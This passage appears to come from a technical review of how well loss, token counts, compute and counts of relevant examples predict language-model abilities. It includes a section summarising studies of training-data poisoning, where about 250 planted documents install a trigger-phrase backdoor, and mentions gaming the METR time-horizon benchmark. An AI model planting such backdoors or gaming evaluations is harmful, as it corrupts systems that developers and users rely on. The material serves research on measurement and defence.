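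Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that appears only in models whose loss is below some threshold. This would explain why Wei and colleagues saw abilities appear at certain model sizes. If every model in a family trains on the same number of tokens, only the larger ones get below the threshold.

On the two exams, the probability given to the correct answer, like accuracy, stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. All-or-nothing scoring, the explanation favoured by Schaeffer and colleagues, can't account for this threshold in probability.

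The evidence is better for tasks that improve gradually than for those that improve suddenly. None of the 28 smaller runs rose clearly above chance on the four hard benchmarks, so the loss threshold of 2.2 is based on only three long runs. The main statistic is the correlation between loss and score across all checkpoints, which would stay high even if larger models scored slightly higher at the same loss. Du and colleagues also took results for Meta's first LLaMA models from published charts. Most points fell on shared curves, but early in training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the charts caused this.

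Still, the result is a serious problem for token counts as a predictor. The runs differed fifteenfold in tokens, but capabilities seemed to depend on the loss that each combination of model size and tokens produced.

### Overtrained models and average scores

Developers now routinely overtrain small models, which could have broken the relationship between size, tokens and loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three datasets to find out. They described each run by its compute C and its ratio of tokens to parameters, M = D/N. If α and β are equal, the Chinchilla formula becomes

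L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η),

where η is half of α, and a and b are constants. (This η is unrelated to the one for repeated text.) The ratio M changes the size of the reducible loss at a given amount of compute, but not the rate at which compute reduces it. On a logarithmic plot, runs with different ratios form parallel lines.

Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to five small runs, only one of them overtrained. They then predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that used 300 times as much compute as all five together. The prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss.

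The loss of an overtrained model is predictable, but extra compute lowers it less. Under the re-estimated Chinchilla constants, training the 1-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion lowers its loss by about 0.03. The same fourfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 0.10 in an efficient run that starts at the same loss and grows in both size and tokens. A rule that requires testing after a fourfold increase in compute would therefore allow quite different amounts of progress between tests in the two cases.

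To get from loss to benchmark scores, Gadre and colleagues used a second formula,

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL),

with ε, k and γ fitted to the data. With one larger run, of 1.4 billion parameters, added to the fit, the two formulas together predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks to within 0.05%, relative to the true value. That looks almost too good, and it partly is. The same method was off by 2.9% for a model trained on another dataset, and leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter run out of the fit raised the 0.05% to 10.6%.

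Individual tasks were much harder to predict. For the model with the 0.05% average, the relative error was 5% on an easy science test and 26% on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model can pick the continuation of a described scene. For one of the other datasets, the error on HellaSwag was 82%. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, but a safety evaluator usually cares about a particular ability.

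The 17 tasks were also ones on which a 154-million-parameter model had already scored at least 10 points above chance. Choosing such tasks was a sensible way to avoid fitting noise, but it means the study's predictions are about how abilities improve after they appear and are of little use for forecasting when a missing ability will appear.

### Predicting accuracy directly from the training budget

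Some researchers think the detour through loss is unnecessary. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens at Apple, and predicted accuracy from compute alone. Keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, they fitted

−log Q = A / C^α,

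where Q is accuracy on a benchmark, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0. A and α here are different for every benchmark and have nothing to do with the Chinchilla constants.

The formula produces an S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, a model that starts at 6% accuracy would rise to 25%, then 50%, 71% and 84%. The fastest gains come in the middle, so the ability can seem to arrive suddenly even though the formula has no threshold.

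Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves on training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used them to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as many. Predicting accuracy directly gave an average error of 1.5 percentage points across benchmarks. Predicting the loss on benchmark answers first and then converting it to accuracy gave an average error of 4.4 to 4.7 points, because errors in the first step carried into the second. The direct method's largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

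This is a good argument for the direct method when a developer is planning a run. It matters less once the run has begun, because the developer can then measure the loss instead of predicting it, which removes the first source of error. Krajewski and colleagues found that the loss and similar measures tracked accuracy closely.

The experiment also can't show that compute is a better predictor than tokens. If D is always 20 × N, then

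C = 6 × N × D = 0.3 × D²,

and any curve in compute is equally a curve in tokens. Token count really does work as a predictor under those conditions. It stops working when the ratio changes, and for that case the team fitted a version with separate terms,

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β,

which was off by 1.8 points on held-out runs. It has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, without the E. A benchmark that follows it will improve with both size and tokens, and a small model will again have a ceiling that more text cannot raise.

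Like Gadre and colleagues, the Apple team had to leave out models that scored near chance, and extrapolated only from runs at least 5 points above chance. They say that extrapolation becomes reliable only after a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. A warning would be most useful before that point, when a developer has no usable results to fit.

### Losses on different tokenizers and datasets

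A threshold such as 2.2 has no meaning outside the setup that produced it. The loss is an average per token, and tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths. Longer pieces are harder to predict but there are fewer of them. Researchers can correct for this by converting to bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss in nats / (0.693 × bytes per token).

If tokens average 4.5 bytes, a loss of 2.2 nats per token is about 0.71 bits per byte. The equivalent loss for a model whose tokens average 3.5 bytes is about 1.71 nats per token. A developer who switched from the longer tokens to the shorter ones but kept the threshold at 2.2 would expect the ability too early.

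Differences between datasets are harder to correct. Code is more predictable than prose, so a model trained mostly on code can have a low training loss without being better at answering questions about history. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on the same public set of text. This makes the losses comparable, but models with equal losses may still differ in ability.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used over 6,000 checkpoints to plot models' loss on general text against their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the pretraining data moved the whole curve, and even removing duplicates from a dataset called The Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings had little or no effect. The same was true of switching from a transformer to Mamba, a quite different architecture.

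Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should do about equally well on these benchmarks, but if their training data differ, equal loss is much weaker evidence of similar performance. This is a concern for forecasts across model generations, because developers change the data mixture nearly every time. It is a much smaller problem within a single run, unless the developer changes the mixture partway through.

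The study measured loss on the correct answers, though, which improves smoothly even when accuracy doesn't. One Mamba model's loss on a hard science test followed the curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance. Knowing that two models have equal loss on the answers is therefore not enough to predict when either will pass a test.

### Cases where equal loss does not mean equal ability

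Lourie and colleagues call the pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss) and assume it in their method for small experiments. They restrict it to models trained on the same data. Other work from 2025 and 2026 has tested how far it extends, with mixed results.

Qin and colleagues report a result that supports loss as a predictor. In their experiments, reductions in held-out loss came with better benchmark scores whether the extra text was fresh, repeated or paraphrased. This goes slightly beyond the same-data condition, since the paraphrases turned web pages into formats such as tables and lists of questions. But their models had at most 600 million parameters, too few for most abilities that would interest a safety evaluator.

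Loss seems to be a less reliable predictor when the models come from different developers. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that open models with the same validation loss could score differently across tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would predict this, because the models had different training data.

Mixture-of-experts models are a more serious exception. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nohara, Suzuki and Yokota (2025) varied the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more active compute were more accurate on reasoning tasks. Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor extra computation when answering removed the pattern. Du and colleagues had named this architecture, now standard in leading systems, as a case they hadn't tested.

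Nohara and colleagues also found that memorisation tasks kept improving with more parameters, while reasoning did best at a particular ratio of tokens to parameters. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) calls a skill "data-hungry" if, for a given compute budget, the best model for it is smaller and trained on more tokens than the best model overall, and "capacity-hungry" if the best model for it is larger and trained on fewer. With the same compute, a developer can improve a data-hungry skill by using a smaller model and more tokens than the combination with the lowest average loss, which would be impossible if the skill depended on that loss alone.

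Fine-tuning produces further exceptions. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model that were trained on the same number of tokens and differed only in the strength of weight decay. The version with the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. By the Chinchilla formula, a loss of 2.706 would correspond to training on far fewer tokens, and an evaluator who ranked the three by loss would have expected that version to be the least capable.

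*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a model's loss can fail to predict its later performance. Many post-training methods depend on coverage, which is how much probability the pretrained model gives to good answers. Suppose a developer samples 100 answers from each of two models and keeps the best. If each of the first model's answers has a 1 in 100 chance of being good, at least one will be good 63% of the time. If the second model's chance is 1 in 10,000, the figure is 1%. Both models would fail nearly every single-attempt test, and their average losses could be almost the same, but only the first is close to having a usable ability.

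### How an average can conceal a single skill

The loss averages over every token in the evaluation text, and most tokens are unrelated to any particular skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on knowing a dangerous procedure, and learning it makes the model 20 times as likely to predict those tokens. The loss on those tokens falls by 3 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.00003 nats, which is too little to see on a training curve.

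Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked underneath the average in more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. They followed the loss on individual tokens in fixed passages and found that it usually stayed flat, dropped within a fairly short period, and then stayed flat again. They described each drop with an S-shaped curve,

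token loss at time t ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ × (t − τ))],

where Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness, τ is the moment halfway through it and σ is the standard S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, with many early and progressively fewer later. The team could reproduce how fast the overall loss fell at each stage of training using only the distribution of τ and one average shape for the drop. This is good evidence for the idea, described by Barez and colleagues, that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small, abrupt gains.

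It also means an evaluator can't tell from the loss curve which gains are happening. A fall from 2.3 to 2.2 could come from thousands of unrelated improvements in vocabulary, names and formatting. If the data mixture stays the same, the same improvements tend to come at about the same loss, so a threshold found in one run may work in the next. In examples from three runs with different seeds, the same token's loss dropped at similar times. Changing the mixture can change the order of the improvements. Wang and colleagues used their measurements to give more weight to text the model was about ready to learn, and the overall loss then fell 11% faster.

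One improvement is to measure the loss on text that requires the skill. *Capability Salience Vector* gives different weights to different tokens for each task, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on benchmark answers. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, so a developer would need to check that the narrower measure scales reliably for the skill in question. It may also give little warning, since Howe's alarm based on training loss had a median lead of only 50 updates.

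## Facts and planted behaviours counted by relevant examples

Average loss predicts individual skills poorly, so a forecaster might instead count the training examples relevant to each skill. This is hard with ordinary web text because nobody knows exactly how often a given fact or pattern appears in it. Researchers therefore add their own examples to the training data, which lets them vary the number of exposures and the total token count separately.

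### A behaviour planted with 250 documents

The largest experiment of this kind comes from security research. In a poisoning attack, someone slips text into a model's training data to give it a behaviour its developer doesn't want. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

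The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random through the training text. The documents were meant to teach a narrow, harmless behaviour: producing gibberish after a trigger phrase and writing normally otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens. They used three random seeds for every combination, for a total of 72 models.

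The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's output. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the behaviour did not appear. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

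The behaviour also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, most clearly with 500 documents. Since the documents were spread evenly, models at the same stage had trained on the same number of them. If the behaviour appeared halfway through training, that would be after 6 billion tokens in the standard 600-million-parameter run and 130 billion in the 13-billion-parameter run. A developer who used the small run's token count to predict when the behaviour would appear in the large run would be about 20 times too early. Counting planted documents instead would give a roughly correct prediction.

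Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on success.

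"Near-constant" is a fair but loose description, because if 100 documents fail and 250 succeed at every size, the true requirement could vary by a factor of up to 2.5 between sizes. The behaviours were very simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more examples. They also did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

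### Shares of the corpus too small to teach facts

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They invented people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and mixed their biographies with web text. They counted a fact as memorised if the model completed a sentence about the person exactly.

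A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, including 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% or less of the text. Its accuracy began to climb only when their share exceeded 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%. Increasing the model's size at a fixed share produced the same kind of jump. The jump also appeared when results were scored by loss instead of accuracy, and when the biographies were replaced with exercises in calculating the slope of a line.

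The team extended the 70-million-parameter run to 512 billion tokens, with biographies at 20% of the text, so that the model trained on each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy still remained near zero, so counting exposures is as misleading here as counting tokens.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Training reduces the loss most by using each unit of capacity where it helps most. Storing a fact helps only when the fact comes up, so the value of storing it is proportional to its frequency. The value of more capacity for web text falls as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text contains a term A/M^α, where M is the model's capacity, the value of one more unit is

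α × A / M^(α+1).

Facts become worth storing when their value exceeds this amount. As an invented example, suppose a unit of capacity is worth 3 when used for web text and 2 when used for biographies. Training will then put everything into web text. In a larger model, the next unit might be worth only 1 for web text, and the biographies win. All the biographies in the main experiments were equally common, so they all became worth storing at about the same model size, which explains the sudden jump. The minimum frequency for a fact to be learned is then

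f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

The team tested this formula on 10,000 biographies whose frequency varied widely. The formula predicted an exponent of 1.28, and the measured exponent was 1.15. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. The team found a similar pattern when the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families answered questions drawn from Wikidata, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often each fact appears in training.

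The theory also implies that discarding relevant data can help. A 410-million-parameter model trained on all 1.28 million biographies recalled almost none of them. Keeping a random half and repeating those biographies more often raised accuracy across the full set to 37%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. Even a count of relevant tokens can therefore mislead, because recall depends on how often each separate fact appears.

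Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to be less sharp in real corpora, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty. Their theory predicts what a model will know once it has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity, but not how many tokens that training will take.

### Why the two results are compatible

The biography experiments contain evidence for both views. When biographies made up more than 40% of the text, halving their share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, so the number of exposures per biography stayed about the same. Below 40%, the training needed grew much faster as the share fell. A roughly constant number of exposures therefore suffices once the material is common enough to be worth storing.

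The planted behaviour was probably well past that point. All 250 documents taught the same simple rule, which takes up little capacity and helps predict a lot of text. By contrast, even the smaller set of biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts.

The capacity formula also predicts that the number of exposures needed will change little as models grow, provided the training text grows with them. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens is proportional to N, and the minimum frequency falls as N^(−1.15). Multiplying the two gives

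exposures needed ∝ N × N^(−1.15) = N^(−0.15).

Going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters would lower the number of documents needed by a factor of about 1.6, or 2.4 with the theoretical exponent. Either change could go unnoticed in an experiment that tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents. The calculation is rough because it applies a rule about facts to a planted behaviour, but it removes most of the apparent conflict.

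A conflict could remain when the amount of training text grows but the model stays the same size. Souly and colleagues found that this had little effect over a fourfold range. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found a clearer effect for material that a model has to memorise piece by piece. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions between 1 and 256 times into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens showed weaker memorisation on nearly all tasks than models trained on 100 billion. The larger model needed fewer copies, which is consistent with the capacity argument. For this kind of material, a forecaster needs to know the model's size and the spacing of the exposures as well as their number.

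Planted opinions may also depend on their share of the text, because ordinary text contains competing opinions. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports experiments that planted preferences between pairs of entities. In a 65-million-parameter model, planted text raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points when it made up 0.1% of tokens and by 3 points when it made up 0.001%. A given share had roughly the same effect across model sizes. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%, so a count made during pretraining may not predict the finished model's behaviour well.

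The corrupted share of the training data seems to be the natural measure for predicting general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that perplexity on clean text rises approximately as a power of this share, although the constants change with model size and during training.

### How many exposures a fact needs

In an early study, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on invented biographies, presenting each fact 1,000 times. With that many exposures, the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A single pass through the data can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that one pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through a large web crawl might present it a million times.

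More recent work suggests that fewer exposures can be enough for useful recall. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained models with 360 million parameters on invented facts mixed into ordinary text. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000 exposures. A model may not learn a fact at any single exposure, so *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats recall as a curve that rises with the number of exposures. A forecaster therefore has to choose a recall threshold, as with any other ability.

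The spacing of exposures matters because of forgetting. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about fictional people and events. In the main experiments, they presented a passage ten times, once every 100 updates, and then returned to normal training. The probability of the right answer jumped after each exposure and then decayed. Each tenfold increase in updates since the last exposure erased roughly the same fraction of the gain.

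Gains from repeated exposures to a fact add up only if each exposure comes before the previous gain has gone; otherwise the model starts again from nothing. Chang and colleagues call the longest workable interval between exposures the learnability threshold, and infer that a model will never learn a fact that appears less often, however long training continues. They estimated this interval by extending the decay curves, so the idea of a threshold is better supported than its exact value. Cutting the batch size by a factor of 16 made the estimated interval dozens of times shorter, which is another reason not to apply a count from a small trial run to a larger one.

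The same experiments are direct evidence against using total tokens to forecast knowledge. After 1.5 trillion tokens, a model gained no more from each exposure to a fact than it had after 170 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model, however, gained more per exposure than the smaller one. Extra training text seems to help mainly by presenting more facts more often, without making the model learn each one faster.

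The timing of the last exposure matters too. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted their material only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised it. Inserting it only in the last quarter produced more memorisation than spreading it through the run. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models kept learning and forgetting real facts throughout pretraining, in ways that frequency alone did not explain.

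Too many repetitions can reduce recall. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that trained on the same set of documents 100 times. Its perplexity fell and then levelled off, but its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and later collapsed. An evaluator who relied on either the loss or the exposure count would have expected the model to know more at the end.

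A model may retain part of a fact that it can no longer produce. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), facts taught by repeated statements kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability after the model had stopped answering questions about them correctly. It often answered with the most recently taught fact instead. A failed test may therefore mean that the knowledge is hard to retrieve, and a little more training could bring it back. A model that has never trained on the knowledge should need more training to produce it.

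### Removing hazardous text while total tokens stay the same

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text on biological hazards out of pretraining data but kept the total at 550 billion tokens for every model. One model used unfiltered text. For the others, the team replaced the removed documents with repeated or substitute text. The strictest filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents, many of them harmless, because the team preferred removing too much to removing too little.

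O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team also scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. In this version the filtered models performed at chance, and they showed no overall loss of ability outside biology. Two models with the same size, token count and compute therefore differed in an ability that an evaluator would care about.

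Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They either stopped the model from learning to predict medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token replacement. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so the filtered models predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models of 330 million and 22 million parameters. The second is smaller than any model in the main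 series, so the 7,000 figure apparently comes from extrapolation and is probably less exact than it looks. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored near chance.

### How much later training restores the ability

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their models on scientific papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted 10,000 updates on about 305 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

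This is consistent with 420,000 planted tokens being enough to produce a behaviour, because the planted documents all taught one rule, while the scientific papers contained many separate facts. The team made only two passes through the 24,453 papers, so most of those facts probably had far fewer exposures than the hundreds used in experiments with invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms, and think an attacker would find collecting good text a bigger obstacle than the cost of training.

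Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical tokens replaced needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one that had learned medicine and then had the knowledge suppressed. A model trained with medical documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as many as the suppressed model. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute. A developer who adds relevant text late in a run could therefore create an ability with a small increase in total tokens, especially if the model has learned the material before.

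Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models performed well. A model with a search tool may therefore have an ability that no count of training exposures would predict. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the corpus, but less well for tendencies such as toxicity.

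### Relevant data and the length of tasks

A more speculative idea extends the same reasoning from facts, which are relatively easy to count, to long tasks such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The conjecture is that this horizon grows mainly because developers train models on more data relevant to the tasks.

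The argument treats a long task as a series of subtasks. If a model fails each one with probability h, and the failures are independent, it completes n subtasks with probability (1 − h)^n. It therefore has an even chance of finishing about 0.69/h subtasks, which is 34 when h is 2% and 69 when h is 1%. If h falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, the horizon rises as a power of it:

h ∝ (relevant data)^(−k), so horizon ∝ (relevant data)^k.

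When relevant data grows exponentially over time, the horizon does too.

This fits the roughly exponential growth in measured horizons, but an explanation based on total compute would fit it too. Developers have increased compute, total tokens and relevant data together, so their effects are hard to separate, much as Krajewski and colleagues' fixed ratio of tokens to parameters made compute and tokens impossible to separate. Models can also finish longer tasks by reasoning for longer before answering, without any extra training data. A proper test would hold compute fixed and vary the amount of relevant data, as Gu and colleagues did for biographies.

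The blog post *How to game the METR plot*, from the end of 2025, argues that a developer could raise its model's measured time horizon by fine-tuning on problems in machine learning and cybersecurity, the subjects of many of METR's longer tasks. If so, relevant training data affects the horizon. But only 14 tasks fell in the most important range of lengths at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise the estimate noticeably without the model becoming better at long tasks in general.

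### The difficulty of counting relevant examples

Searching for names is the easiest way to find relevant text, but it can overcount. A passage can mention a person without stating the fact in question, and *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests this as one reason facts seem to need more exposures in natural text than in experiments. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with concepts, whose names are often common English words. That study also had to count words in Dolma, a public corpus, because the training data of the models it tested was not available to search.

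A search can also miss relevant examples. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases in English documents, which a count of French documents would have missed. Their own classifier identifies tokens about medicine, and they acknowledge that some text that improves medical ability may not look medical. Similarly, XML and database records helped Chen, Luo and Pan's models form induction heads, though nobody would have labelled those records as examples of copying.

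Rathi and Radford suggest directly estimating how much each example influences an ability, instead of judging the example by its subject. Chen, Luo and Pan did this, but only in small models and for a mechanism that researchers already knew how to detect.

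## Benchmark scores through a long pretraining run and after it

Developers can rarely count the relevant examples for every ability they care about, so they mostly follow a large model's progress by testing its checkpoints. Few publish the results, but the technical report *ZGCM-1* (2026) includes scores for 54 checkpoints of a dense model with 7.39 billion parameters, taken between 40 billion and 4.19 trillion training tokens. The Zhongguancun Academy and a partner institute in China developed the model.

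### Scores from 40 billion to 4.2 trillion tokens

The ZGCM team tested each checkpoint without fine-tuning, using the same questions and settings. The scores below are percentages, each averaged over five neighbouring checkpoints. T means trillion tokens. The last column shows the share of each benchmark's total gain reached by about 1 trillion tokens.

| Benchmark | Subject | 0.04–0.07T | About 1.0T | About 2.5T | 3.7–4.2T | Share of gain by 1.0T |
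|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Ambiguous pronouns | 50.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 84% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 19.0 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 67.9 | 79% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 24.8 | 60.8 | 72.4 | 78.8 | 67% |
| MMLU | Academic exams | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 66% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 25.0 | 56.1 | 69.7 | 75.9 | 61% |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 57% |
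| HellaSwag | Continuing a scene | 24.6 | 42.8 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 56% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 53.8 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 74.9 | 52% |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 49% |
| Minerva Math | Harder mathematics | 6.8 | 20.4 | 32.8 | 38.4 | 43% |
| GSM-Symbolic | Reworded GSM8K problems | 1.2 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 39% |

At the start, the model scored at about chance on nearly all the multiple-choice tests (chance is 50% on WinoGrande and PIQA, 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on the others). By 1 trillion tokens it was well above chance on all of them. Scores on tests of everyday knowledge and of working out what pronouns refer to rose early, while at least half the gains in programming and the harder mathematics came later. The MMLU score had made 92% of its total gain by 2.5 trillion tokens and rose only 2.6 points after that, while the HumanEval score rose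 another 7.1 points.

Some abilities hardly appeared at all. After all its later training, the best version of the model that the team fully checked fixed 2 of 50 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified and completed 2 of 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The released model scores 97.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, so it was not weak in general. Nor had it lacked relevant examples, since the team had trained it on about 5.9 billion tokens of recorded software work. (The SWE-bench set-up limited each turn to 1,024 tokens of output, which may have cut off a model trained to reason at length.)

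### How small test sets blur the dates

Most of these tests used between 50 and 200 questions. MMLU had 1,425 and HellaSwag 1,004, but OpenBookQA, Minerva Math and GSM-Symbolic had only 50 each, so a single answer moved the score by two points. If a model's true accuracy is p, a test of n questions has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

At 50% accuracy, this is about 7 points for 50 questions, 3.5 points for 200 and 1.3 points for 1,425.

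The error in the date, measured in training tokens, equals the error in the score divided by how fast the score is rising. Between 1.0 and 2.5 trillion tokens, GSM-Symbolic rose about 16 points per trillion, so an error of 7 points would move the date on which it passed 40% by roughly 450 billion tokens. MMLU is a much larger test, so the error in its score is smaller. Early in the run, when MMLU was rising 22 points per trillion, that error would move the date by about 60 billion tokens. After 2.5 trillion tokens, MMLU rose less than 2 points per trillion, and the same error would move the date by about 700 billion.

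Using the same questions at every checkpoint removes some of this noise from comparisons within a run. It doesn't help an evaluator determine when the model's underlying ability passed a fixed threshold, because an unrepresentative set of 50 questions skews the score at every checkpoint.

### Abilities that disappear between checkpoints

Dating an ability by its first success also assumes that the ability lasts. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues found tasks where it doesn't. They used public checkpoints from two fully open model families, OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion).

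One test gives the model a few solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that follows the pattern answers 4, while one that does the arithmetic answers 8. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% at 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Scores swung similarly on tests of common misconceptions and trick questions, but rose smoothly on ordinary benchmarks.

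The drop to zero probably exaggerates the change inside the model. Every question offers the same kind of tempting wrong answer, so a moderate shift in the model's preference can flip its answers across the whole test at once. But the swings also appeared when Wen and colleagues measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. One more update on a random document barely changed the results, so the swings are not jitter from one update to the next. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow methods compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent stretch of data determines which kind the model uses. Larger models showed the same instability on harder tasks.

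ZGCM-1's published checkpoints are about 125 billion tokens apart in the middle of the run, so a lapse lasting 40 billion tokens could fall between two of them. An evaluator who tested during a lapse would wrongly conclude that the ability had not yet appeared. Testing two or three neighbouring checkpoints helps guard against this error and takes little extra effort.

### Changes in the data and learning rate during a run

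The training data also changed about 1 trillion tokens into ZGCM-1's run. For the first 0.99 trillion tokens, the team ordered ordinary text from simple to complex vocabulary and mixed in code and mathematics separately. For the next 3.2 trillion, it dropped this ordering, raised the shares of code and mathematics, and added a collection of specialised reasoning text. Mathematics scores may have improved late because mathematics takes longer to learn or because the later data contained more of it, and a single run isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

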